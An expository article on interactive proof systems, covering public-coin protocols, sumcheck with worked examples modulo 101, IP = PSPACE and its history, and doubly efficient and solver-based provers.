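Goldreich and colleagues have the verifier send all the relabelled graphs at once and the prover answer in a single message. The chance of error is the same, because when the claim is false, all the graphs together contain no information about any of the coin flips. For two graphs with 1,000 vertices, the verifier needs only to shuffle the labels 20 times and compare 20 answers. Shu and colleagues include this protocol in their benchmark for AI models.

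### Doing without the hidden coin

If the prover could see the verifier's coin, it could repeat the result back and pass every round, even with two identical graphs. Seeing the relabelling would be just as useful, since the prover could undo it and see which edge list the verifier started from. So this protocol doesn't work under Babai's rules.

Goldwasser and Sipser (1986) showed in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* how to replace hidden coins with public ones. Their method turns the original claim into a claim that some set is large, then tests the set's size with random questions that the prover is allowed to see.

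For graphs, one can start by counting relabelled copies. *A* has 4 different copies, one for each choice of isolated vertex, and *B* has 12. There are 16 copies altogether if the graphs are not isomorphic, and fewer if they are, because isomorphic graphs have the same copies.

These counts depend on how symmetric each graph is, which makes them awkward to compare. The solution is to count *pairs*, each made up of a copy and a symmetry of that copy (a relabelling that leaves its list of edges unchanged). *A* has 6 symmetries, because any rearrangement of the triangle's corners gives the same edges. *B* has 2, because the path can be left alone or reversed. That makes 4 × 6 = 24 pairs for *A* and 12 × 2 = 24 for *B*. A graph with *n* vertices always has *n*! pairs. For two four-vertex graphs, the full set therefore has 48 pairs if they are not isomorphic and 24 if they are.

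The verifier can't list this set for large graphs, but it can easily check that a single pair belongs to it if the prover also supplies the relabelling that produces the copy from *A* or *B*.

To test the set's size, the verifier chooses a random *hash function* that turns each pair, written as a string of bits, into a 7-bit value. Each output bit records whether a random selection of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. The verifier also picks one of the 128 possible values as a target. It announces the function and the target, and the prover must find a pair in the set that hashes to the target.

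A larger set is more likely to contain such a pair. Any particular pair hits the target with probability 1/128, and any two different pairs both hit it with probability 1/128². For a set *S*, this gives

$$\frac{|S|}{128} - \frac{|S|\,(|S|-1)}{2\cdot 128^2} \;\le\; \Pr[\text{some pair in } S \text{ hits the target}] \;\le\; \frac{|S|}{128}.$$

The subtracted term corrects for cases in which more than one pair hits the target. A prover can succeed at least 30.6% of the time with 48 pairs, but at most 18.75% of the time with 24. Over 1,000 trials, an honest prover would average at least 306 successes and a cheating one at most 188. If the verifier requires 250 successes to accept, its chance of making the wrong decision is less than 1 in 10,000.

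Nothing in this test has to be secret. The two graphs determine the set before the verifier picks the hash function, so even a prover that knows the function and the target can't add anything to the set.

Babai and Moran give a slightly different public-coin protocol for connected graphs. They treat the two graphs as one larger graph and count its symmetries. If the original graphs are isomorphic, the larger graph has twice as many symmetries as it otherwise would, because the two halves can swap places. Random hashing can again detect the factor of two.

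The method of Goldwasser and Sipser turns any hidden-coin protocol into one with public coins, adding at most two messages. The prover uses hashing to show, roughly, that a large set of the verifier's possible coin tosses would lead it to accept. Hidden coins therefore don't extend the range of provable claims, contrary to what Goldwasser and colleagues had expected. The lecture notes of Sudan and Glasser (2007), in *6.841 Advanced Complexity Theory*, present a version in which the verifier always accepts a true claim from an honest prover, regardless of luck with the hashing.

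### Graphs may have short certificates after all

Graph non-isomorphism is a good illustration, but it may not really need an interactive proof. When Babai and Moran wrote about it in 1988, they knew of no better bound on the length of a non-isomorphism proof than the running time of the best algorithm, which was roughly exponential in the square root of the number of vertices. In 2015 Babai presented a much faster algorithm. It runs in *quasi-polynomial* time, which means at most

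$$2^{(\log n)^c}$$

steps for some constant *c*. This grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. A verifier that can afford this much time doesn't need a prover at all.

Graph non-isomorphism may even have certificates of polynomial length. It belongs to AM, the class of problems with a two-message public-coin protocol, in which the verifier sends random bits, the prover replies, and the verifier checks the reply without tossing any more coins.

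Any AM protocol can be repeated until the probability of a wrong verdict on each *n*-bit claim is below 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ such claims, so a random question string leads to the wrong verdict on fewer than one of them on average. At least one string must therefore lead to the right verdict on all of them. If someone published that string, a prover could write down a reply to it without any exchange. Goldreich and colleagues, who credit this observation to Michael Sipser, use it to show that graph non-isomorphism has short certificates for a verifier that already has a suitable string for each size of graph.

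Nobody knows a fast general way to find such strings. But many complexity theorists find it plausible that some problems solvable in exponential time require exponentially large circuits, even if the circuits can use certificates. If so, a program could quickly compute a short list of strings that work as well as random ones. The prover would write down a reply to every string on the list, and the verifier would accept if most of the replies passed. Every problem in AM would then have short certificates, so AM would equal NP.

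This would put non-isomorphism in NP, but nobody has proved the assumption. The interactive protocol doesn't depend on it.

### Why a few messages are probably not enough

A public-coin protocol with ten messages can't prove much more than one with two. Babai showed that any public-coin protocol can be cut down to two messages, the verifier's random bits and the prover's reply, as long as the number of messages stays fixed while the claims get longer.

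The main trick is to have the verifier go first. In the original protocol, the prover sends a message *x*, the verifier asks a random question, and the prover replies. In the shortened protocol, the verifier first sends many independent random questions. The prover then sends a single *x* and a reply to each question, and has to do well on most of them.

A cheating prover now has the advantage of seeing the questions before it chooses *x*, but it has to use the same *x* for all of them. If *x* is 100 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible values. With enough questions, the verifier can bring the chance that any particular *x* works below 2⁻²⁰⁰. The chance that *some* *x* works is then below 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

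Each step that reduces the number of messages makes the remaining ones longer. A protocol can apply such a step a fixed number of times and still have messages of polynomial length. Babai and Moran improved the method so that one step halves the number of messages, however many there are. But reducing *n* messages to two would take about log *n* halvings, and the increases in length would compound beyond any polynomial.

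Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos showed that protocols with a fixed number of messages probably can't handle all of coNP, which includes every claim that a formula has no satisfying assignment. Their result concerns the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of classes that extends NP and coNP. An NP claim has the form "some *w* passes this test", and a coNP claim has the form "every *w* passes this test". Claims at the next level combine these forms, as in "for some *w*, every *u* passes this test" or "for every *w*, some *u* passes this test". Each further level adds another alternation between "some" and "every". Most complexity theorists believe every level contains problems that the levels below it don't.

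Babai and Moran give a short proof that if every coNP claim had a protocol with a fixed number of messages, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. To prove a claim of the form "for some *w*, every *u* passes", the prover could send *w* and then use the protocol for the remaining coNP claim. The combined protocol would still have a fixed number of messages, so it could be reduced to two, which would put the claim in AM. Every problem in AM can also be expressed in the form "for every *w*, some *u* passes". The two kinds of second-level claim would then have the same power, and this would cause the collapse.

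This is also evidence that graph isomorphism is not NP-complete. If it were, every coNP claim would reduce to a claim that two graphs are not isomorphic. The two-message protocol would then work for all of coNP, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

Nobody has ruled out such a collapse, so the limit on short protocols is conditional. If the hierarchy doesn't collapse, any protocol that covers all unsatisfiable formulas needs more and more messages as the formulas grow. Sumcheck, the protocol that complexity theorists use for these claims, takes one round per variable.

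## How can a prover establish a count or a winning strategy?

Suppose a prover claims that a formula with 100 variables has exactly *k* satisfying assignments. The verifier could ask how many of those assignments have *x*₁ = 0 and how many have *x*₁ = 1. If the two numbers don't add up to *k*, the verifier rejects. If they do add up but *k* is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too. The verifier tosses a coin to pick one, asks the prover to split it according to *x*₂, and continues until every variable has a value. It can then check the last number itself by testing whether that single assignment satisfies the formula.

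This protocol almost never catches a lie. A dishonest prover needs only one false number in each pair, so the verifier may have to pick the false one 100 times in a row, which has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

Sumcheck repairs the protocol by having the verifier ask about a new number that depends on both numbers, instead of choosing one of them to check. If the prover lied about either one, the claim about the new number is almost certainly false too. Defining the new number requires values of the formula at inputs other than 0 and 1, so the prover and the verifier first turn the formula into a polynomial.

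### Turning a formula into a polynomial

*Arithmetisation* means rewriting a logical formula as a polynomial that agrees with it on inputs 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. *Lecture Notes 22*, from a course on complexity theory, uses these rules:

| Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| not *a* | 1 − *a* |
| *a* and *b* | *ab* |
| *a* or *b* | 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which equals *a* + *b* − *ab* |

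Under these rules, the formula

$$(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_2 \lor x_3)$$

becomes the polynomial

$$g(x_1,x_2,x_3) = (x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2)(1 - x_2 + x_2x_3).$$

For each of the eight assignments, *g* is 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't, so the eight values add up to the number of satisfying assignments, which is 4 here. If *x*₂ is false, *x*₁ must be true and *x*₃ can be either true or false, which gives two assignments. If *x*₂ is true, *x*₃ must be true and *x*₁ can be either, which gives two more.

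But *g* is also defined for inputs where the formula is not. For example, *g*(5, 3, 10) = (−7)(28) = −196. This number has no logical meaning, but the verifier can calculate it as easily as *g*(1, 0, 1).

The protocol does all its arithmetic modulo a prime number, which is 101 in this example. It replaces each number with its remainder on division by 101, so −196 becomes 6. The count is at most 8, so its remainder identifies it. The remainders modulo a prime form a *field*, which means that one can add, subtract and multiply them, and divide by any of them except zero.

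Over a field, a polynomial in one variable of degree *d* (its highest power) has at most *d* roots. The difference between two polynomials is zero wherever they agree, so two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree at no more than *d* points. While a false table of zeros and ones may differ from the true table in a single entry, a false polynomial of low degree differs from the true one almost everywhere, so the verifier can find a lie by checking one random point.

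### A complete run modulo 101

The prover claims that the formula has 4 satisfying assignments.

1. The prover leaves *x*₁ open, writing it as *X*, and adds up *g* over the four settings of *x*₂ and *x*₃. It sends the result, 2*X* + 1. At *X* = 0 this is 1, the number of satisfying assignments with *x*₁ false, and at *X* = 1 it is 3, the number with *x*₁ true. The verifier checks that 1 + 3 = 4. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5. Since 2 · 5 + 1 = 11, the claim becomes "with *x*₁ = 5, the remaining sum is 11".
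2. The prover leaves *x*₂ open as *Y*, adds *g*(5, *Y*, 0) and *g*(5, *Y*, 1), and sends 10 − 13*Y* + 4*Y*². The values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 1, which add up to 11 as they should. The verifier picks 3, and the claim becomes 10 − 39 + 36 = 7.
3. Only *x*₃ remains. The prover sends *g*(5, 3, *Z*) = 14 − 21*Z*, whose values at 0 and 1 are 14 and −7. They add up to 7. The verifier picks 10, and the claim becomes 14 − 210 = −196, which is 6 modulo 101.
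4. The verifier works out *g*(5, 3, 10) for itself, gets 6, and accepts.

The prover sent seven coefficients, and the verifier evaluated *g* once. With *n* variables, adding up the values directly takes 2ⁿ evaluations, while sumcheck takes *n* rounds and one evaluation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which uses sumcheck to prove facts about how a language model was trained, notes that the protocol reduces a claim to a simpler one but doesn't settle it. To settle it, the verifier must always evaluate the polynomial at one point.

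### Chasing a false count

Suppose the prover claims that the same formula has 5 satisfying assignments. It can't send the correct polynomial, 2*X* + 1, because 1 + 3 is not 5. It might send 3*X* + 1, which passes the check because 1 + 4 = 5. The verifier picks *X* = 5, and the prover now has to defend the value 16, although the true value is 11.

The lines 3*X* + 1 and 2*X* + 1 meet only at *X* = 0. If the verifier had picked 0, the false claim would have turned into a true one, and the prover could have answered every later question honestly. The chance of this was 1 in 101.

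The next polynomial may be quadratic, which gives the prover slightly more freedom because it can choose one that agrees with the honest polynomial at two points. The values at 0 and 1 must add up to 16 modulo 101. For example, −62 + 47*Y* − 8*Y*² meets this condition and agrees with the honest polynomial, 10 − 13*Y* + 4*Y*², at *Y* = 2 and *Y* = 3. If the verifier picks 3 again, the claim becomes 7, which is true, and the prover escapes detection. If the verifier picks 4, the claim becomes −2, but the true value is 22.

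In that case the prover has one more chance. The honest polynomial is now 33 − 44*Z*, and the prover might send 33 − 68*Z*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to −2. The two polynomials agree only at *Z* = 0. If the verifier picks 10, the prover's polynomial gives 60 modulo 101, but *g*(5, 4, 10) is 98, so the verifier rejects.

The prover can only succeed if the verifier picks a point of agreement in at least one round. There is at most one such point in the first and last rounds and at most two in the middle round, so the soundness error is at most

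$$\frac{1}{101} + \frac{2}{101} + \frac{1}{101} = \frac{4}{101},$$

or about 4%.

This calculation depends on the order of the messages. If the prover knew in advance that the verifier would pick 5, it could send 58*X* + 24. The values at 0 and 1 add up to 5 modulo 101, and the value at 5 is 11, which is correct, so the prover's remaining claim would be true and later checks would not expose the lie. The verifier therefore has to choose each number after it receives the polynomial, but it can then reveal the number.

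The verifier must also reject any polynomial whose degree is too high. With a polynomial of degree 100, the prover could match the honest values at 100 of the 101 points and still make the sum equal 5.

### Larger formulas, and a count of zero

*Sable* (2026), which applies sumcheck to the calculations inside language models, gives the general bound. If the polynomial has *n* variables and degree at most *d* in each, and the field *F* has |*F*| elements, then

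$$\text{soundness error} \le \frac{nd}{|F|}.$$

For the three-variable example, this gives 6/101, because it allows for degree 2 in every round. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) also states the sharper version, which uses a separate degree for each variable and gives 4/101. The paper relies on a proof of the basic soundness theorem that the proof assistant Isabelle has checked.

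A more practical case is a formula with 100 variables, each occurring in at most three clauses. The degree in each variable is then at most 3. With a field of about 2⁶¹ elements, which fit in 64-bit machine words, the error is at most 300/2⁶¹, or about one in 7.7 quadrillion. The prover sends 100 polynomials with four coefficients each, about 3 kilobytes in total.

The same protocol can prove that a formula has no satisfying assignment, since this means that its count is zero. So it handles every claim in coNP, including claims for which nobody knows a short certificate. To prove that a formula is a tautology, the prover shows that the count for its negation is zero.

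In the 61-bit field, however, a sum of zero might only mean that the count is a multiple of the prime, since a formula with 100 variables can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ satisfying assignments. *Lecture Notes 22* avoids this by using a prime between 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺¹ for a formula with n variables. For 100 variables, this also reduces the error to about 2 × 10⁻²⁸. The verifier could instead run the protocol with two different 61-bit primes. Their product is greater than 2¹⁰⁰, so a wrong count must be wrong modulo at least one of them.

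In *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992), the prover chooses a large prime and supplies a short certificate that it is prime, so the verifier doesn't have to find one.

The prover needs to know more than the fact that the count is zero. Take the unsatisfiable formula

$$(x \lor y) \land (\lnot x \lor y) \land \lnot y,$$

which becomes (*x* + *y* − *xy*)(1 − *x* + *xy*)(1 − *y*). Adding up the values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 gives the honest first message, *X* − *X*². This is zero at both 0 and 1, but at *X* = 5 it is −20. A prover that only knew the formula was unsatisfiable might send the zero polynomial. It would pass the first check, and then have to defend the claim that the remaining sum is 0 when it is really −20. The verifier would almost certainly reject, even though the original claim was true.

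### From counting to "for some" and "for every"

A *quantified* Boolean formula has "for some" or "for every" in front of each variable. For example, the formula "for every *x* there is some *y* such that exactly one of them is true" is true, because *y* can be the opposite of *x*. The formula "there is some *y* such that for every *x* exactly one of them is true" is false, because no fixed *y* is the opposite of both values of *x*. Deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete, so every problem in PSPACE reduces to it.

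To count satisfying assignments, one adds the values at 0 and 1 for every variable. For a quantified formula, one adds them for each "for some" and multiplies them for each "for every". The result is zero exactly when the formula is false. In the example, the polynomial for "exactly one of *x* and *y* is true" is (*x* + *y* − *xy*)(1 − *xy*), so the two statements become

$$\prod_{x\in\{0,1\}}\ \sum_{y\in\{0,1\}} (x+y-xy)(1-xy) = 1 \cdot 1 = 1$$

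and

$$\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}}\ \prod_{x\in\{0,1\}} (x+y-xy)(1-xy) = 0 + 0 = 0.$$

The verifier can remove these operations one at a time, as in sumcheck. When it reaches a product, it multiplies the two values instead of adding them. With many variables, the sums and products can produce an enormous number. Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, avoids this by replacing each sum with the rule for "or", *a* + *b* − *ab*. The final value is then always 0 or 1, and the prover has to show that it is 1.

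A more serious problem is that the degree can double at each product or "or" step, because the step combines two polynomials in the remaining variables. A polynomial that starts with degree 3 could have degree 3 · 2⁴⁰ after 40 steps. The prover's first message might then contain more than three trillion coefficients, too many for the verifier to read.

Shen's *IP = PSPACE* (1992), a three-page simplification of the original proof, solves this with a *degree reduction*. Only the values at 0 and 1 matter for the truth of the formula, and 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. So one can replace a polynomial *P*(*x*) by the straight line through its values at 0 and 1:

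$$(RP)(x) = (1-x)\,P(0) + x\,P(1).$$

Applying *R* to every open variable after each quantifier keeps the degree down. This preserves the truth value but changes the values at other points, so the verifier must also check each reduction.

The quadratic from the worked example shows how this check works. Let *P*(*Y*) = 10 − 13*Y* + 4*Y*². Its values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 1, so the reduced polynomial is the line 10 − 9*Y*, which equals −17 at *Y* = 3. Suppose the prover has claimed this value of −17. It now sends the unreduced polynomial *P*. The verifier calculates

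$$(1-3)\cdot 10 + 3 \cdot 1 = -17,$$

which matches the claim. It then discards the 3 and picks a new random number for *Y*, say 7, and the next claim is *P*(7) = 115, or 14 modulo 101. If −17 had been a lie, the prover would have had to send a different quadratic, which could agree with *P* at no more than two points.

With *n* variables, there are *n* quantifiers and *n*(*n* + 1)/2 reductions. Katz shows that, if the formula has *m* clauses of three literals each (a literal is a variable or its negation), the soundness error is at most

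$$\frac{3mn+n^2}{|F|}.$$

For 100 variables and 300 clauses, the protocol takes 5,150 rounds. The 61-bit field is large enough this time because the final value is always 0 or 1. The probability of error is about one in 23 trillion.

Shamir's original proof kept the degree low by renaming variables. After each "for every", he introduced fresh copies of the earlier variables and used the copies from then on, so that no variable stayed around for long enough to build up a high degree. SLMath's *Worksheet 3* (2023) describes a formula as *simple* if at most one "for every" stands between the quantifier of a variable and any place where the variable occurs. The formula

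$$\exists x_1 \forall x_2\,\big((x_1 \lor x_2) \land \forall x_3\,(x_1 \lor x_3)\big)$$

is not simple, because two of them stand between ∃*x*₁ and the last *x*₁. Renaming makes a formula at most quadratically longer, but Shen's method leaves the formula alone.

### The limit for a single prover

Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, proved that the protocol for quantified formulas reaches as far as any interactive proof can. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs with one prover, and the theorem states that

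$$\mathrm{IP} = \mathrm{PSPACE}.$$

The protocol shows that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. To prove the converse, one has to show that a program with polynomial memory can decide, without a prover's help, any problem that has an interactive proof.

The program considers the tree of all possible conversations between the verifier and a prover. It labels each complete conversation 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects, then works backwards. Where the prover sends the next message, the program takes the highest value among the continuations, because the best prover would choose that one. Where the verifier sends the next message, it takes the average, weighted by how likely each message is. The value at the root is the highest probability that any prover could have of getting the claim accepted. This is at least 2/3 if the claim is true and at most 1/3 if it is false.

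The tree is exponentially large, but the program can explore it one branch at a time, storing only the current conversation and a running value for each message in it. This takes polynomial memory. Mittmann (2006), in *IP = PSPACE*, credits this direction to Christos Papadimitriou in 1983, two years before anyone defined interactive proofs. It follows from his result about a closely related kind of game.

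A problem outside PSPACE has no interactive proof with a single prover, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. With two provers that can't communicate, the verifier can cross-check their answers, and the limit rises to NEXP.

### The discoveries of 1989 and 1990

Few people expected interactive proofs to be this powerful. In *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, Babai recalls thinking it plausible that they couldn't even handle all of coNP. Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had supported this view by constructing an artificial oracle relative to which some coNP claims have no interactive proof.

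In 1989 Seinosuke Toda proved that every problem in the polynomial hierarchy reduces to counting, so an interactive proof for counting would cover the whole hierarchy. The blog post *the speed of communication* (2012) names Toda's result as one of the spurs for the work that followed. On 27 November that year, Noam Nisan e-mailed a few friends that he had found an interactive proof with several provers for the permanent, a quantity as hard to compute as any count in #P. Fortnow kept asking whether one prover would be enough. He, Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Nisan had a one-prover protocol by 11 December and announced it by e-mail two days later.

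The permanent of a square matrix is defined like the determinant, but without the minus signs. If a matrix of zeros and ones records which of *n* people are willing to do which of *n* jobs, its permanent is the number of ways to give each person a different job they are willing to do. One can write the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix in terms of *n* smaller permanents, just as the opening protocol splits one count into two.

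Lund and colleagues found a way to replace two claims about permanents with one. If the claims concern matrices *C* and *D* of size *r*, the permanent of

$$C + x(D-C)$$

is a polynomial in *x* of degree at most *r*. It gives the permanent of *C* at *x* = 0 and that of *D* at *x* = 1. The prover sends this polynomial, and the verifier picks a random *x* and continues with the single matrix at that point. A lie about either *C* or *D* almost always becomes a lie about the new matrix. Babai and Fortnow, and also Shamir, later applied the same idea directly to formulas, which gives the simpler protocol of the worked example.

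The announcement set off a race to extend the method to PSPACE. Babai estimates that at least a dozen people took part, all knowing that the first to e-mail a proof would win. Shamir announced his by e-mail on 26 December 1989. On 17 January 1990, Babai, Fortnow and Lund circulated their proof that every problem in NEXP has a two-prover interactive proof.

Babai's article presents the result as a story about King Arthur and Merlin. Merlin knows that there is no way to seat Arthur's 150 knights at the Round Table with only friendly neighbours, but he has no short proof. After reading the December e-mail, he writes to Arthur that he can now prove it by showing that a certain matrix with more than 103 million rows has permanent zero. He offers an error probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

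### Proving that White can force a win

The claim that White can force a win within *k* moves has the same structure as a quantified formula. White has some first move such that, for every reply by Black, White has some next move, and so on, until White has won. The formula uses a few true-or-false variables for each move and further variables for the positions that arise. It puts "for some" before the variables for White's moves and "for every" before those for Black's. It can count an illegal move as a loss for whoever makes it.

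Chess on an ordinary board is a single finite game, so complexity theorists study a generalised version on boards of any size. *Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems* (2020) explains that the difficulty of deciding whether a player can force mate in *k* moves depends on how *k* grows with the board. If *k* is fixed, as in "mate in two", a program can find the answer in polynomial time without a prover. If *k* can grow polynomially with the size of the board, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so a prover can use Shamir's protocol to establish a win.

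Fraenkel and Lichtenstein (1981) proved in *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n\*n Chess Requires Time Exponential in N* that generalised chess without a limit on the number of moves is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. A forced win may take exponentially many moves, and a formula with variables for every move would be too long for the verifier to read. Most complexity theorists believe that EXPTIME is larger than PSPACE, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, generalised chess without a move limit has no interactive proof with a single prover. Two provers that can't communicate could still establish a win, because EXPTIME lies within NEXP.

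For a bounded game, the protocol can be much shorter than a written strategy. In the 40-move game with ten options at each move, a full strategy for White would fill 100 exabytes. Each move takes four true-or-false variables, so the whole game takes 160. Suppose the formula needs 2,000 variables in all, including those for the positions, and 10,000 clauses. The protocol would then take about two million rounds. Most of the prover's messages would contain at most three numbers, so all the messages would total about 48 megabytes. With the 61-bit field, the soundness error would be about one in 36 billion.

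Adding ten moves for each player would make the written strategy ten billion times as long, but it might increase the number of variables by only half, to 3,000. The prover's messages would then grow to only about 110 megabytes.

However, a program that plays the game perfectly can't necessarily act as the prover. The verifier asks for the values of polynomials at random points, which don't correspond to positions on the board. In a tiny game, White chooses *x* = 0 or 1, then Black chooses *y* = 0 or 1, and White wins unless *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. A perfect player chooses *x* = 1 and wins. But the polynomial for White's result is 1 − *y* + *xy*, and the verifier may ask for its value at *x* = 5 and *y* = 3, which is 13.

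This value depends on all four ways the game could go. The random numbers 5 and 3 give each of them a weight, and the prover has to add up the weights of those that White wins:

| *x* | *y* | Weight at (5, 3) | White wins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1 − 5)(1 − 3) = 8 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | (1 − 5) · 3 = −12 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 5 · (1 − 3) = −10 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 5 · 3 = 15 | Yes |

The total is 8 − 10 + 15 = 13. The results after White's bad move *x* = 0 affect the answer, although a perfect player would never make that move.

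In the 40-move game, a question about the end of the game involves a sum like this over all 2¹⁶⁰ settings of the move variables. A perfect player could name the winner for any one setting, but it would still have to compute the sum, which finding good moves doesn't require. By contrast, a program that computes permanents can serve as the prover for its own results because, as Lund and colleagues note, the prover in their protocol only has to answer questions about the permanents of other matrices.

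## How much work must an honest prover do?

IP = PSPACE allows the prover unlimited computing power, but every real prover, including an AI model, has a limit. Interaction lets the verifier check the answer quickly, but it doesn't reduce the work of finding it. In sumcheck, the first message alone requires the prover to add up values over every setting of the remaining variables. A formula with 100 variables has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ assignments, and a computer that evaluated a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years.

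A better protocol probably can't fix this for every formula. Suppose an honest prover could prove any unsatisfiable formula unsatisfiable in polynomial time. One could then run the prover and the verifier on the same computer. The verifier would accept if the formula was unsatisfiable and almost certainly reject if it wasn't, so together they would solve satisfiability quickly. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024) points out that every problem in NP would then have a fast randomised algorithm, which most complexity theorists don't believe.

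Researchers have therefore set a more modest goal. If a program can already solve a problem in polynomial time, the prover should also run in polynomial time and the verifier should be much faster. If the problem is harder, the prover should at least not take much longer than a good solver takes to find the answer.

### Checking a circuit layer by layer

A protocol is *doubly efficient* if the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier is much faster. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies such protocols for AI safety because AI models are powerful but computationally bounded.

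Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum introduced the best-known example in 2008, in a paper subtitled "Interactive Proofs for Muggles". Muggles are the people without magic in the Harry Potter books, and the prover in this paper, unlike Merlin, is an ordinary computer.

Their protocol treats a computation as a circuit of gates arranged in layers. Each gate adds or multiplies two numbers from the layer below. In a small example with the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, two gates in the middle layer compute 1 · 2 = 2 and 3 · 4 = 12, and the output gate multiplies the results to get 24. The arithmetic is again modulo 101.

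1. The prover claims that the output is 24. It sends the line 2 + 10*X*, which gives the first middle gate's value at *X* = 0 and the second's at *X* = 1. The verifier checks that 2 · 12 = 24. It then picks a random number, say 5, and the claim becomes "the line has the value 52 at 5".
2. The verifier now has to turn this claim about the middle layer into one about the inputs. The value at 5 gives the first gate a weight of 1 − 5 = −4 and the second a weight of 5, so 52 should equal (−4)(1 · 2) + 5(3 · 4). This is a sum over the gates in the layer, so sumcheck applies. One can write the inputs as *f*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + *y*, where *x* selects the gate and *y* selects one of its two inputs. The weight is 9*X* − 4, and the prover sends

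$$(9X-4)\,f(X,0)\,f(X,1) = -8 - 6X + 38X^2 + 36X^3.$$

The polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are −8 and 60, which add up to 52. The verifier picks 3, where the polynomial equals 1,288. The prover then sends the line *f*(3, *Y*) = 7 + *Y*, whose values at 0 and 1 are 7 and 8. The weight at 3 is 23, so the verifier checks that 23 · 7 · 8 = 1,288. It then picks 10, and the claim becomes *f*(3, 10) = 17. The verifier knows the inputs, so it computes 1 + 6 + 10 = 17 itself and accepts.

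The verifier never computed the middle layer. In a larger circuit, each layer takes more rounds because numbering the gates requires more variables, but the principle is the same. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) explains that if a value in one layer is wrong, some value in the layer below must be wrong too. A false claim about the output therefore almost always leads to a false claim about the inputs, which the verifier can recognise.

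For a circuit with *S* gates, *d* layers and *n* inputs, the verifier's running time is roughly

$$n + d\log S,$$

ignoring some logarithmic factors. The original prover's time was polynomial in *S*. According to *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013), Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Justin Thaler reduced it to about *S* log *S*, and a parallel implementation later made the prover 40 to 100 times faster in practice.

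Take a circuit with a trillion gates, 1,000 layers and a million inputs. Ignoring constant factors, the verifier needs about a million steps to handle the inputs and another 40,000 for the layers. The prover needs about 40 trillion steps, compared with one trillion to evaluate the circuit without proving anything. The verifier can be this fast only if the circuit's wiring is regular enough for it to work with a short description of the wiring.

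The number of layers also matters. If each step of a computation depends on the one before, the circuit may have about as many layers as the computation has steps, and the verifier saves almost no work. In 2016 Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum found a protocol that avoids this problem for polynomial-time computations that use little memory, at most a small fixed power of *n*. Their prover still runs in polynomial time, their verifier takes almost linear time in *n*, and the number of messages doesn't grow with the input. The prover splits a long computation into shorter ones by sending the contents of the memory at intermediate moments, which only works well if the memory is small enough to send. The protocol then checks the shorter computations together.

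### Turning a solver into a prover

Polynomial-time protocols don't cover finding a satisfying assignment or counting all of them exactly. Solvers for these problems may need exponential time in the worst case but are often fast in practice, while a textbook sumcheck prover always goes through the whole truth table. Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023) think this is why nobody had used interactive proofs to check such solvers. In *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, they designed a prover that reuses the solver's data.

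Their solver uses *binary decision diagrams*, which represent formulas as flowcharts. Each node tests whether one variable is true and leads to one of two further nodes, until the path ends at "true" or "false". Paths that continue the same way share nodes. The flowchart for "an odd number of these 100 variables are true" only has to track whether the number so far is odd or even, so it needs just 199 nodes, while the truth table has 2¹⁰⁰ rows.

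A diagram can also be read as a polynomial. If the node for *x* leads to a part with value *u* when *x* is false and to a part with value *v* when *x* is true, the node's value is

$$(1-x)\,u + x\,v.$$

When a variable is 0 or 1, this formula gives the value of one branch, and at other numbers it combines both. Take the same statement with two variables, at *x* = 5 and *y* = 3. If *x* is false, *y* has to be true, so that branch has the value 3. If *x* is true, *y* has to be false, so that branch has the value 1 − 3 = −2. The whole diagram has the value (1 − 5) · 3 + 5 · (−2) = −22. With 100 variables, the prover can answer the same kind of question in 199 steps, without summing over 2¹⁰⁰ assignments.

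The diagram's polynomial also gives the number of satisfying assignments. When every variable is set to ½, its value is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. (Modulo 101, ½ is 51, because 2 · 51 = 102 leaves remainder 1.) The prover can therefore start with a claim about this one value.

The solver builds a diagram for each part of the formula and combines them. As in Shen's protocol, the verifier also asks about the quadratic polynomials that arise before each degree reduction. Couillard and colleagues found that these polynomials correspond to intermediate stages of the standard algorithm for combining diagrams, provided the algorithm handles one variable at a time. The solver has therefore already done most of the prover's work, and the prover only has to evaluate the polynomials at the verifier's random points.

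If the solver takes time *T*, the prover takes time proportional to *T*. The verifier's time is proportional to *n*² times the size of the formula, however large the diagrams become.

The paper's program, blic, solved 96 of 172 quantified formulas from a 2022 solver competition, with a limit of ten minutes each. Of three established solvers, CAQE solved 98 without producing certificates, PGBDDQ solved 91 and DepQBF solved 87. Certification had an overhead factor of about 2.8 over computing the diagrams. With a 61-bit prime, the soundness error was at most about one in 800 million.

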